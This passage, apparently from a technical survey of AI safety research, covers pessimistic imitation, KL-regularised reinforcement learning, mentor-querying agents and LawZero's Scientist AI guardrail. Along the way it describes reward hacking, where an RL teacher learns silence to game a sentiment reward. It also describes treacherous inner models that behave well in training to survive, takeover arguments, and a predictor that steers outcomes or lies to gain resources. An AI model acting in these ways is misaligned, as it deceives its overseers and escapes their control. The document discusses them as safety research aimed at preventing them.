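Because the total is finite, the query probability must fall toward zero, but the agent may never stop querying the mentor. For example, a query probability of 1/√t at step t satisfies the theorem, and would mean about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and infinitely many overall. The limit on the total is also very loose: for the travel agency, with equal priors, it is about 2 × 10^50.

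Theorem 5, the safety result, shows that events which would be very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, as long as the true theory remains plausible and an action has the same effects whoever chose it. With two actions, 1,000 steps, a prior of 0.1 and α = 0.001, its bound on the imitator's probability of causing an event falls below 1 only if the demonstrator would cause that event with a probability under about 10^(−345,000). The result shows that a limit exists but gives no usable figure for practical risks. The authors think the bounds could be much tighter.

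Cohen (2021) presented the paper on the AI Alignment Forum as a *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the problem that a learned model may itself contain an agent with its own aims. Here, such a model would be a theory that predicts the demonstrator perfectly until the agent inside it chooses to have it predict something catastrophic. Because the imitator asks the demonstrator when plausible theories disagree, one such theory can't determine the imitator's action by itself.

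Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that there could be very many wrong theories. If each of N wrong theories errs at a different moment, the imitator may need about N queries to eliminate them all. The number of queries then grows in proportion to 1 divided by the prior of the true theory, and for a theory of a human being Christiano put that prior below 2^(−10^14). Cohen agreed about the worst case, and added that the bound in the paper is worse still. But he called that case preposterous as a description of the real world, where most wrong theories would make early mistakes and be eliminated together. The remaining concern would be how much weight treacherous theories have relative to the true one. Cohen expected that ratio to be manageable, since a treacherous theory has to compute the right answer and also decide when to depart from it, which should make it more complex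 than the true theory.

Christiano replied that a part of a program can take more bits to specify than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and run it. A treacherous theory only 100 bits shorter than the true theory would have 2^100 times the true theory's weight. Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, sketched an algorithm whose queries depend mainly on this ratio of weights. Christiano accepted the sketch for deterministic humans, but still gave significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more. Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure the ratio.

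Evan Hubinger first objected that the paper avoided the problem by assuming the learner is a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection after Rohin Shah explained that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which might select a treacherous model, rather than the resulting model. Hubinger still thought that most of the danger lies in the ways real training departs from Bayes' rule. Kosoy and Cohen replied that the problem exists even for perfect Bayesians, so solving it for them is progress.

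### Staying close to a learned imitation

An imitator can do little that its demonstrator couldn't, so developers often add reinforcement learning. To keep the reward from pulling a language model into strange behaviour, they penalise it for moving away from a base model that imitates human text. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(agent ‖ imitation) = average of log(agent's probability ÷ imitation's probability), over what the agent does

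With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A budget of 10 nats is enough to turn a behaviour that the imitation produces once in 22,000 cases into one that always occurs.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this precaution can fail. Suppose a human would never take some action, but a good imitation of that human gives it a probability of 0.1% because the data can't rule it out. An agent that copies the imitation exactly, and so takes the action 0.1% of the time, is at distance zero from the imitation but at infinite distance from the human.

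A reward-seeking agent can exploit such leftover probability on a large scale, and the proof again uses twins. Every theory of the human has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward. If the twin's program is 14 bits longer, it has at least 1/16,384 of the original's weight, and no data from before the event can reduce that fraction. When the event comes, the agent can switch to the reward-seeking behaviour for a one-time penalty of about 9.7 nats. In Cohen and Hutter's agent, such a twin blocks the unprecedented action, because the agent plans for the worst prediction. An ordinary imitation instead gives the twin's behaviour some probability, which the reward-seeking agent can amplify.

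The distance from the base policy depends on how many bits it takes to describe the reward, the event and one further number, but not on how the human behaves or how long the agent continues afterwards. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events yet to happen. The paper proves that this happens extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Changing the measure of distance doesn't help either. Under total variation distance (the largest difference between the two policies' probabilities for any event), only reward-maximising actions become more likely than under the base policy, even if that policy is the trusted human's own.

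The theorem assumes an idealised imitator that weighs every computable theory. To see whether anything similar happens in practice, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines and also served as the agent's base model. A second model scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the agent's reward. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so mutual silence was a simple and reliable source of reward. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns, and staying silent after that used almost none. With 10 nats it did the same less consistently.

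Cohen and colleagues doubt that a real teacher would stay silent like this in even one conversation out of 22,000, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than its 10-nat budget suggests. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. The experiment had only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one because the agent had learned too little. It shows an agent exploiting a simple behaviour that the base model had failed to rule out, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is itself simple.

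The paper's proposed repair uses the pessimistic imitator of 2021, which never gives an action a higher probability than the human would, as long as the true theory is plausible. An agent that diverges from the imitator by at most 10 nats then diverges from the human by at most 10 nats too, and giving any probability to an action the human would never take makes the divergence infinite. When the plausible theories disagree, there may be no policy within the limit, so the agent must be free to decline to act and ask for help. Nobody has tested the repair, because nobody knows how to approximate the imitator efficiently. An ensemble of models might be a start, but the paper expresses hesitation about using one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant theories.

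A commenter on LessWrong's page about the paper questioned whether imitation is the weak point, arguing that a system that can work out what deserves reward in a new situation can probably also work out what normal behaviour would be there. Someone replied that reward applies more widely than imitation, since one could reward a cure for malaria even if no human would take the steps that led to it. As that example suggests, forbidding inhuman behaviour may limit what a superhuman system can achieve. The authors concede this and aim for performance that is "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman".

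### Whether imitation alone is dangerous

The silent teacher appeared because reinforcement learning selected for a behaviour that the base model would rarely have produced on its own. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained only to imitate humans would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore imitate humans very poorly.

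The first half of that argument is weaker than it looks. No human has had the means to take total control, so the historical record is little evidence of what people, or good imitations of them, would do with such means. The second half doesn't depend on the record in the same way, but it covers only extinction, and a tyrant might want to keep people alive to rule over them.

Most of the article answers six published arguments for the opposite view. In most of these arguments, some part of the imitator takes over the whole. In Christiano's version, intelligent beings in a hypothetical universe produce the imitator's data and insert well-timed errors to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world from some range of worlds worth exploiting. A theory that picks from the same range without the beings is simpler, so the imitator should prefer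 it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a system able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which could discover that controlling humans serves its ends. The reply is that a planner inside an imitator only computes a plan, and the argument doesn't show that any part of the system would carry it out. Yudkowsky had earlier suggested that a predictor needs a goal-directed part to decide what to think about, and that this part might seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part has never seen its choices affect anything outside the computation, so the simplest theory available to it excludes the outside world. David Krueger worries that "do this optimally" can be a simpler description of human actions than "do this as a human would". But no human data looks like someone taking over the world to be sure of finishing a task, and a capable imitator would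 notice the difference. Gwern Branwen imagined a model that comes to see its own output as a story about a superintelligence. According to the article, a human author couldn't write a plan that would work in reality, so a faithful imitation of that author wouldn't either.

The last argument adapts one by Hubinger and others about a network with a goal-seeking part that behaves well during training to survive it. Cohen and Hutter object that an imitator's training gives such a part no reason to believe in a future beyond the current computation. They add that its only useful work during training would be to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. Since a constant "yes" would work equally well, training should gradually remove the goal-seeking part. They don't consider this second objection conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture and is more complicated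 if the two parts share parameters.

All this applies to imitators that are not further trained for reward. The article recommends that regulators restrict long-term planning agents and treat imitators separately, so that disputes over rules for the safer systems don't delay rules for the dangerous ones.

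## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations, without weighing theories

The pessimistic agent and the pessimistic imitator both decide when to ask by comparing weighted theories, and the weights are hard to calculate in complex environments. Plaut and colleagues' agent decides without theories of the world, by comparing its current situation with those in which it has already consulted the mentor. It asks again if none is close enough.

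### A model of avoiding catastrophe

In each of T rounds, the agent receives an input, a list of n numbers describing the situation. Suppose the hospital's dosing system gets one number per patient, a kidney reading between 0 and 1, and has to choose between a full dose and a half dose. It either picks a dose itself or asks the doctor, who follows a fixed policy. If it asks, it sees which dose the doctor gave.

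Every choice has a payoff, the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. Any irreparable harm counts as a catastrophe, including a serious medical error. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether:

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

An agent with a payoff of 0.9999 in every round has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds.

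Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, for the same inputs. Plaut and colleagues want expected regret to approach zero as T grows. They also want the number of queries to be sublinear, meaning that the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help approaches zero too.

The agent never observes a payoff. In a hospital, for example, staff can see whether a patient bled, but not how likely the bleed was. The agent therefore learns only from the mentor's choices, and the designers don't have to define catastrophe. The guarantees hold simultaneously for every payoff function that meets the assumptions.

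They are only as good as the mentor, though. If the mentor will almost certainly cause a disaster eventually, an agent that does the same has almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to use AI at all where no such mentor exists.

### Why occasional queries are not enough

Theorem 4.1 in the paper is an impossibility result. For any algorithm that makes a sublinear number of queries, the worst-case expected regret tends to 1. In the worst case, then, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid. The theorem holds even if the readings are independent and uniformly distributed, and even if the agent knows all of them in advance.

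The proof divides the scale of readings into f equal sections and flips a fair coin in each to decide which dose is right. The right dose has a payoff of 1 throughout the section. The wrong dose has a payoff of 1 at the section's edges, falling to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. L is the limit on how fast payoffs can change along the scale. Since both doses have the same payoff at the edges, the right dose can switch from one section to the next without a jump in payoffs. A query in one section gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in any section where it hasn't asked.

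The number of sections in the construction can't be too large or too small, so the proof uses the square root of queries × rounds. If there were as many sections as rounds, the wrong dose would be so nearly safe that even an agent that always chose it would avoid catastrophe with a probability of at least about e^(−L/2), or 61% for L = 1. If there were fewer sections than queries, the agent could ask once in each section.

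Suppose L = 1 and the agent may make T^(2/3) queries. In a million rounds, it makes 10,000 queries, there are 100,000 sections, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in three. In a trillion rounds, it makes 100 million queries, but there are 10 billion sections, and its chance falls to about four in a million.

### Two assumptions that make the problem solvable

Plaut and colleagues call their assumption about similar situations local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any two inputs x and x′,

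|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

The left side is how much copying the mentor's action from the other situation changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe. If L = 0.5 and two patients' readings differ by 0.01, giving one patient the dose the doctor chose for the other changes that chance by at most 0.005.

Local generalization isn't enough by itself, because the construction behind Theorem 4.1 satisfies it. The mentor's policy must also come from a class simple enough to learn, and the agent must know this class. Learning theorists have two standard measures of simplicity.

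The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs for which its policies can produce every combination of actions. Suppose the doctor gives half doses below some cut-off reading and full doses above it. For one patient, either dose is possible with a suitable cut-off. For two patients with different readings, no cut-off gives the full dose to the lower reading and the half dose to the higher one, so the class has a VC dimension of 1. In the construction for Theorem 4.1, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

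The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on even the best learner by choosing each input after seeing the learner's earlier answers. It is infinite for cut-offs, because the opponent can always present a reading between the highest one known to get a half dose and the lowest one known to get a full dose. Whatever the learner predicts for that reading, some cut-off that is still possible would make the prediction wrong.

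The main theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is enough for any sequence of inputs, or a finite VC dimension, which is enough if the inputs are σ-smooth. Inputs are σ-smooth if no set of them is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. For example, if σ = 0.1, a reading in any round has at most a 10% chance of falling in a given band that covers 1% of the scale.

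A learnable policy class isn't enough without local generalization either. Suppose the doctor gives half doses within one narrow interval and full doses everywhere else, and any departure from the doctor's choice is fatal. The class of such policies has a VC dimension of only 2. But an agent that makes a sublinear number of queries will probably never ask about a patient in the interval, and over a long series of patients it will almost certainly have to treat one. The paper proves that regret again tends to 1.

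### The algorithm and its rates

The algorithm starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, all with equal weight. Each round then goes as follows:

1. With a fixed probability, the agent queries the mentor as a random check. It then reduces the weight of every policy that would have chosen a different action.
2. If there is no random check, the agent draws a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and notes the action it proposes.
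3. The agent searches its file of past inputs for the nearest one where the mentor took that same action. If the distance is above a threshold, it queries the mentor and adds the new case to the file. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The weighting is a version of Hedge, a standard learning algorithm from 1997. The agent weights policies the mentor might be following, so it never needs a posterior over how the world works. It still needs an assumption similar to realizability, that the mentor's policy is in the known class of policies.

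Hedge limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's choice, and the distance test limits the cost of each departure to L × threshold. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe can't fall short of the mentor's by more than the sum of the shortfalls in single rounds. Regret is therefore at most the number of mistakes × L × threshold. With the best settings in the paper, Theorem 5.2 gives these orders of magnitude, where d is the VC or Littlestone dimension and D is the greatest distance between any two inputs:

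expected regret: (dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

expected queries: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) × log T + Dⁿ)

The table shows what this means for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Numbers per input (n) | Distance threshold | Mistakes | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

With ten numbers per input, the agent asks in 72% of rounds and may still be 52 percentage points more likely than the mentor to cause a catastrophe. The threshold has to be coarse because similar cases are rare in ten dimensions. Even a grid with ten positions along each axis has 10 billion points. The agent would need about 10^42 rounds to bring the regret down to 0.01.

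These figures understate the regret because they omit the natural logarithm of a million, which is about 14. Including it raises the regret to 0.14 for one number per input and to about 7 for ten. Regret can't exceed 1, so the second figure guarantees nothing. The method also takes a lot of computation. For smooth inputs with n = 1, the list can contain 410,000 policies if the VC dimension is 1, and around 10^56 if it is 10.

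Total regret can approach zero even though harm is irreversible, because the designers set the threshold according to T. An agent meant for a longer deployment uses a stricter threshold from its first round.

Plaut and colleagues give another algorithm, with explicit constants, for when each input is a single number. It works even when the mentor uses cut-offs and an opponent chooses every input. The algorithm divides the scale into small intervals, asks the mentor once in each, and splits an interval in half after using it a certain number of times. Suppose the mentor uses a single cut-off, L = 1, and the inputs lie between 0 and 1. With initial intervals of length 1/20,000, the agent's regret over a million rounds is at most 0.01, and it makes at most 100,000 queries.

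### When an action changes what comes next

In this model, the agent and the mentor face the same inputs. If the agent's dose damages a patient's kidneys and so changes tomorrow's reading, the comparison assumes that the doctor would have faced the damaged kidneys too. The 2024 paper therefore left open whether an agent that gets only one attempt can keep both its regret and its queries sublinear when some actions are irreversible.

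Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that it could, under assumptions similar to those above. They use a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Some states may be unreachable from others, and nobody resets the agent. The agent and the mentor start in the same state and then act separately. Regret is the difference between their expected total rewards. If the agent's first action permanently reduces the reward it can get, regret includes the loss from every later step. The pessimistic agent's guarantee does not count such losses.

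Without a mentor or some other help, the task is hopeless. The paper illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which.

The proof turns a solution to an easy problem into a solution to a hard one in three steps, called reductions. It begins with any learner that predicts the mentor's actions well if it sees the right answer after every round. Showing this learner the answer in only k of T rounds, chosen at random, multiplies the bound on its mistakes by at most T/k. Adding the distance test then keeps the harm from each mistake small, as in the earlier algorithm, and the result is an agent that avoids catastrophe.

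The final reduction uses the same algorithm. Because the agent never sees payoffs, its guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including functions that represent the probability of moving into a given set of states. The agent's chance of being in any set of states therefore stays close to the mentor's. The reward it loses is at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe model. If that regret approaches zero as T grows, so does its average loss per step.

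The 2025 paper also improves the rates for avoiding catastrophe. Because one policy in the class, the mentor's own, predicts the mentor perfectly, the new proof requires fewer random checks for the same number of mistakes. Regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), with T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) queries. For a million rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is about 0.03 with 32,000 queries for n = 1, and 0.53 with 534,000 queries for n = 10. A designer can also lower the regret by allowing more queries. With 100,000 random checks and a distance threshold of 0.00001, the regret for n = 1 falls to about 0.0001, with roughly 200,000 queries.

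In the Markov decision process, the 0.03 becomes an average loss of 3% of the maximum reward per step, and the 0.53 becomes a loss of 53%. The answer to the open problem is therefore yes in principle, but when states have many dimensions, the agent would need an enormous number of steps before the guarantee was useful.

Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs exact distances between states, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, still a major open problem. In their example, two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, size alone would be a poor measure of similarity, and a better measure would have to place the spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know how the measure works, but it does need correct distances from it.

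They also assume that the agent can observe the complete state. Suppose the doctor knows that a patient takes a medicine that blocks clearance of the drug, but the dosing system gets only the kidney reading. Two patients with the same reading are then at distance zero, so the system would copy the dose from one to the other without asking, even though the doctor would treat them differently.

### An advisor who never enters a trap

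Several years earlier, Vanessa Kosoy had used weighted theories to obtain a regret bound for irreversible environments, which can contain traps, or states that permanently lower the reward an agent can achieve. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent that can either act directly or delegate the action to an advisor and watch what the advisor does.

The advisor must be what Kosoy calls sane, meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and, in every state, has at least a small probability ε of taking the best long-term action. If every action is safe, even an advisor that chooses at random can be sane, and an agent that always delegated to such an advisor would perform badly.

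The agent considers a finite number of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. At the start of each interval, it samples a hypothesis from the posterior and works out the best policy under it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor has some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. If the advisor has no chance of taking it under even one hypothesis, the agent delegates to the advisor. The agent permanently discards hypotheses whose probability becomes too low.

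Because the advisor sometimes takes the best action, the agent can learn which actions are safe and then choose the best of them more often than the advisor does. Its regret relative to the optimal policy approaches zero as the agent gives more weight to distant rewards. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 agent has a guarantee only relative to its mentor, but that mentor may occasionally do something irreversible.

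Kosoy's bounds have explicit rates, unlike those for the pessimistic agent. The agent's regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards at each step. If the agent looks about a million steps ahead, these expressions are about 0.032 and 32. But both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With ten hypotheses, this multiplies them by about 32, which raises the regret bound to 1, the maximum, even before the remaining factors are included.

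The result also requires finitely many states. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent could then eventually ask about every state, whereas in the real world the same state never occurs twice. Their measure of distance removes this restriction but leads to the exponential growth with the number of dimensions, which Kosoy's bound avoids.

### Learners that may say "I don't know"

The idea of a learner that recognises the limits of its knowledge predates both lines of work. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", after which it receives the right answer, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate answer makes the entire run a failure. The learner must fail with probability at most δ, and it can say "I don't know" only up to a fixed number of times.

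Li and colleagues' simplest general method keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. If the hypotheses all agree, the learner replies. Otherwise it says "I don't know", and the answer it then receives eliminates at least one hypothesis, so it says this fewer times than there are hypotheses. In their example, one patron of a bar starts a fight whenever present, unless a certain other patron is there to stop it. With 20 patrons there are 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner says "I don't know" at most 379 times. A learner that memorised the outcome for each group of patrons might have to say it more than a million times.

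However, a learner that must never be wrong may have to ask for help very often. Suppose the answer is yes only if certain features out of 40 are all present. A learner that is allowed to guess can learn the rule with at most 41 mistakes, but one that must always be right may have to say "I don't know" on the order of a million times.

The doctor's cut-off is even harder to learn. A learner that must not err has to keep saying "I don't know" as long as it keeps getting readings between the highest known half dose and the lowest known full dose. Plaut and colleagues use local generalization to avoid this. Once the gap is narrow enough, a wrong dose does so little harm that the agent can stop asking.

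Li and colleagues designed their framework for exploration, where an agent has a reason to try an option it recognises as unknown. In their navigation example, an agent assumes that an unfamiliar road costs nothing, takes it, and so discovers the cheapest route. An agent that must avoid catastrophe also needs to tell familiar options from unfamiliar ones, but it uses that ability to decide when to hold back.

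Their learner also assumes that the right hypothesis is among those it considers. They left open how to adapt the framework to cases where it isn't.

### Abstaining when nobody is available

A mentor may be too expensive or too slow to respond. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026, studies an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain for a reward of 0. Otherwise, it follows an existing policy, which can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well for familiar inputs, and its reward changes gradually with distance from them.

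Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if the average distance of inputs from familiar ones is infinite. But if all inputs are too far from familiar ones, even a cautious agent has no safe way to find out whether acting would help, and no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

Their algorithm draws a ball around the familiar inputs and always abstains outside it. Inside, it divides the space into small cells and acts in each one until the results show that acting there does harm. The radius of the ball is the logarithm of the number of rounds, or about 14 for a million rounds. This limits how much the agent can lose in one trial. For i.i.d. inputs from any fixed distribution, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

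The guarantee becomes useful only in very long runs. For a million rounds with one number per input, the bound is about 1.9 million, with the logarithms included and the constants set to 1. This is more than an agent that always abstained could lose, which is at most 1 million.

The agent still learns by trial and error, within limits its designers consider tolerable. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is strictly irreparable, because later rewards can eventually make up for any loss. They suggest studying environments with traps, where no later reward would undo the damage.

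## A predictor without goals, placed behind a guardrail

The Scientist AI is built around the Predictor, a neural network that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Unlike the agents in the last two sections, whose caution limits which actions they take, the Predictor takes no actions. Ordinary software releases or withholds its estimates. Its designers worry mainly about goals that it might acquire in training. Their central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, but the limit depends on two quantities that nobody knows how to measure.

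Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, introduced the design without equations. They argued that current training gives AI systems goals nobody chose, because models pick up human drives such as self-preservation by imitating text and learn to pursue results by earning rewards. They proposed instead a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. To keep the system from influencing events through its forecasts, they suggested having it forecast an imagined world where it didn't exist or had no effect.

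In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues have the Predictor forecast the effects of its own answers. They rely on training to keep the Predictor from choosing answers for the sake of those effects.

### Separating facts from claims

Much of what people write is false or meant to persuade, so before training, software rewrites each source as a statement that is true even if the source's claims are false. Direct measurements, outputs of computer programs and proved theorems count as facts. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a certain source made a certain claim at a certain time. In the hospital, a laboratory reading would enter the data as a fact, while a patient's answer about other medicines would enter as "the patient said on 3 May that they take no other medicines".

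Whether the patient takes no other medicines is then a latent variable, which the Predictor has to infer because the data don't show it directly. For every reported claim, the design requires the Predictor to consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation for why someone made it. The patient may have told the truth or forgotten a medicine. Similarly, the Predictor can treat a thousand web pages asserting that the Earth is flat as evidence about their writers and still give the claim a probability near zero.

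A second network, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might be relevant to a question. The Predictor estimates the probability of each, and the system can average over several sets of these statements to improve its answer. Users ask questions in the form reserved for facts, so they get the Predictor's own estimate rather than an imitation of what a person would say.

This only works if the factual form keeps its meaning in fields like psychology, where nearly all the data are communication acts. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the verified facts mainly serve to teach the network how to express a property of the world. The network then has to use that form in subjects where verified facts are scarce. The 2026 paper treats this transfer as an assumption for experiments to test. It also lists what the rewriting software must achieve but doesn't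 supply a finished algorithm.

The Predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and its training loss measures how far its answers are from the Bayesian posterior, with zero loss only for the exact posterior. For the second hospital patient, a perfect Predictor would put the chance of a bleed from a full dose at 1.6%, the average over the three theories. The strong bound in the harm-bound paper was 60% for the same patient at α = 0.01. The Scientist AI thus averages over theories instead of using the one that gives the highest chance of harm, and any extra caution has to come from the threshold for releasing answers.

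### Training that ignores consequences

A forecast can change what it predicts. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients who a system predicts will die, more of its forecasts of death will come true. A developer who tried several versions in the hospital and kept the one with the best record could end up choosing one that forecasts death too often.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he sees a serious flaw in rewarding question-answering AIs for good predictions in the future, which is how earlier researchers expected to train them. Such a system could gain by lying now if the lie got it more computing power or made the world easier to predict.

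Consequence-invariant training removes these rewards. The training loss, the updates to the network and the choice between saved versions must not favour a Predictor because of what its answers would cause. The Predictor still learns to forecast consequences and has to answer questions such as "How likely is a bleed if the system releases a forecast of 5%?", but training never rewards it for making the bleed more or less likely. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview, calls answering such hypothetical questions accurately an open problem. If developers record what happens after the system releases a forecast, they can add the records to the dataset for a new training run.

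The formal definition uses what the paper calls consequence shuffling. A shuffle, σ, matches each possible world with another that has the same past, in such a way that every event keeps its prior probability. Write Q(y | x) for the Predictor's estimate of the probability of y given x. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

Its answer therefore stays the same when the shuffle replaces the events in the question with their counterparts. The exact posterior has this property, because a shuffle changes neither the prior nor the data. A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its shuffled version alike at every update.

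Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a random walk. A counter moves one step left or right each turn, and the Predictor forecasts the probability of a step to the right. Any forecast between 25% and 75% becomes the actual probability. (The printed formula has an inequality reversed, but the paper's conclusions require this version.) The Predictor could therefore steer the counter to position 5 by forecasting 75% when the counter is to the left of 5 and 25% when it is to the right. All these forecasts would be accurate, so testing their accuracy would not reveal the steering.

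The relevant shuffle is a mirror that swaps left and right. If a consequence-invariant Predictor forecasts 75% at position 3, it must forecast 25% at position −3. Steering towards 5 requires 75% at both positions, so no consequence-invariant Predictor can do it. Such a Predictor can still steer towards 0 by forecasting 25% at 3 and 75% at −3, because the mirror leaves 0 in place. The paper also describes a counter that moves around a circle from a random starting point. This allows more shuffles, which together rule out steering towards any particular position.

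The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which the paper doesn't analyse. The requirement of consequence invariance also applies only to the training process. A network with random initial weights breaks the symmetry by making lopsided errors, and a partly trained one may do the same. A Predictor that steers could still arise by accident, even though consequence-invariant training doesn't reward steering.

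When several forecasts would each come true, as with the counter, software outside the Predictor chooses among them. It must follow an explicit rule that people can audit, such as choosing the forecast with the lowest predicted harm.

### When the guardrail withholds an answer

Accurate answers can also do harm. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a hypothetical user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates the probability at 55%. The guardrail then uses the same Predictor to estimate the chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm. That estimate is 30%, so the guardrail withholds the answer.

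The exact rule uses log-odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. With κ as the release threshold, the guardrail withholds an answer if

log-odds of H after releasing it − log-odds of H after abstaining ≥ κ

Suppose the doctor will give the second patient a full dose if the system releases its forecast, and a half dose otherwise. The Predictor estimates a 1.6% chance of a bleed with the full dose and 0.8% with the half dose. Releasing the forecast therefore raises the log-odds of a bleed by 0.70, so the guardrail withholds it at κ = 0.5 and releases it at κ = 1.

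For small probabilities, log-odds measure proportional change, which can give strange results. At κ = 0.5, the guardrail releases an answer that raises the chance of harm from 50% to 55%, a rise of 0.20 in the log-odds, but withholds one that raises it from one in a million to two in a million, a rise of 0.69. The paper sets a minimum probability to keep log-odds finite, and a high enough minimum would let the second answer through.

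The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe default. That may not be true in a hospital, and Bengio and colleagues say that settings where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis.

The limit κ applies to a single answer, while A_safe caps how much running the guarded system over the whole deployment can raise the log-odds of H, compared with a system that never answers. The guardrail checks κ using the trained Predictor's own estimates, which may be wrong, whereas the definition of A_safe uses the exact posterior. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its guarded deployment exceeds A_safe. This could happen, for example, if the Predictor underestimates harm so often that the guardrail releases many answers it should have withheld.

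Many answers can each stay below κ but together exceed A_safe, so even the exact posterior might count as dangerous. If it doesn't, as the paper has to assume, a Predictor that converges on the posterior becomes safe in the limit. But real training stops before reaching the limit and might pass through dangerous Predictors on the way.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 5.26 applies at every step of training. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the posterior. They then define two quantities:

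- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks have random initial weights.
- C_bad is a limit on the factor by which training can raise the dangerous share within any band.

According to the theorem, at every step t,

P_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

where P_t(dangerous) is the probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor by step t. The proof is short once one grants the "no large enrichment" condition, that a finite C_bad exists. (Training must also never reach a set of Predictors to which the random starting weights give zero probability.) The probability of a dangerous Predictor is a sum over the bands:

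P_t(dangerous) = sum of P_t(band) × P_t(dangerous | band)

P_t(dangerous | band) is at most C_bad times the dangerous share in that band at the start, by the definition of C_bad. That share is at most R_shell, by the definition of R_shell. Each term is therefore at most P_t(band) × C_bad × R_shell. The band probabilities add up to 1, so the sum is at most C_bad × R_shell.

The following table uses invented numbers, with C_bad = 10.

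| Band | Dangerous share at the start | Highest dangerous share after training | Trained Predictors in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High loss | 1 in a million | 10 in a million | 1% |
| Low loss | 3 in a million | 30 in a million | 99% |

The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 30 = 29.8 in a million, just under the theorem's bound of 30 in a million. Training can move almost every network from the high-loss band to the low-loss band without affecting C_bad, which depends only on changes within a band.

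Bengio explained the guarantee to 80,000 Hours as protection against anything a randomly initialised network could do only with incredible luck. The theorem needs a stronger premise, as the 2026 paper acknowledges, because R_shell depends on how many of the networks in the low-loss band are dangerous. Random networks almost never predict well, so at the start this band contains only the extremely rare ones that do so by chance, and those networks are very capable.

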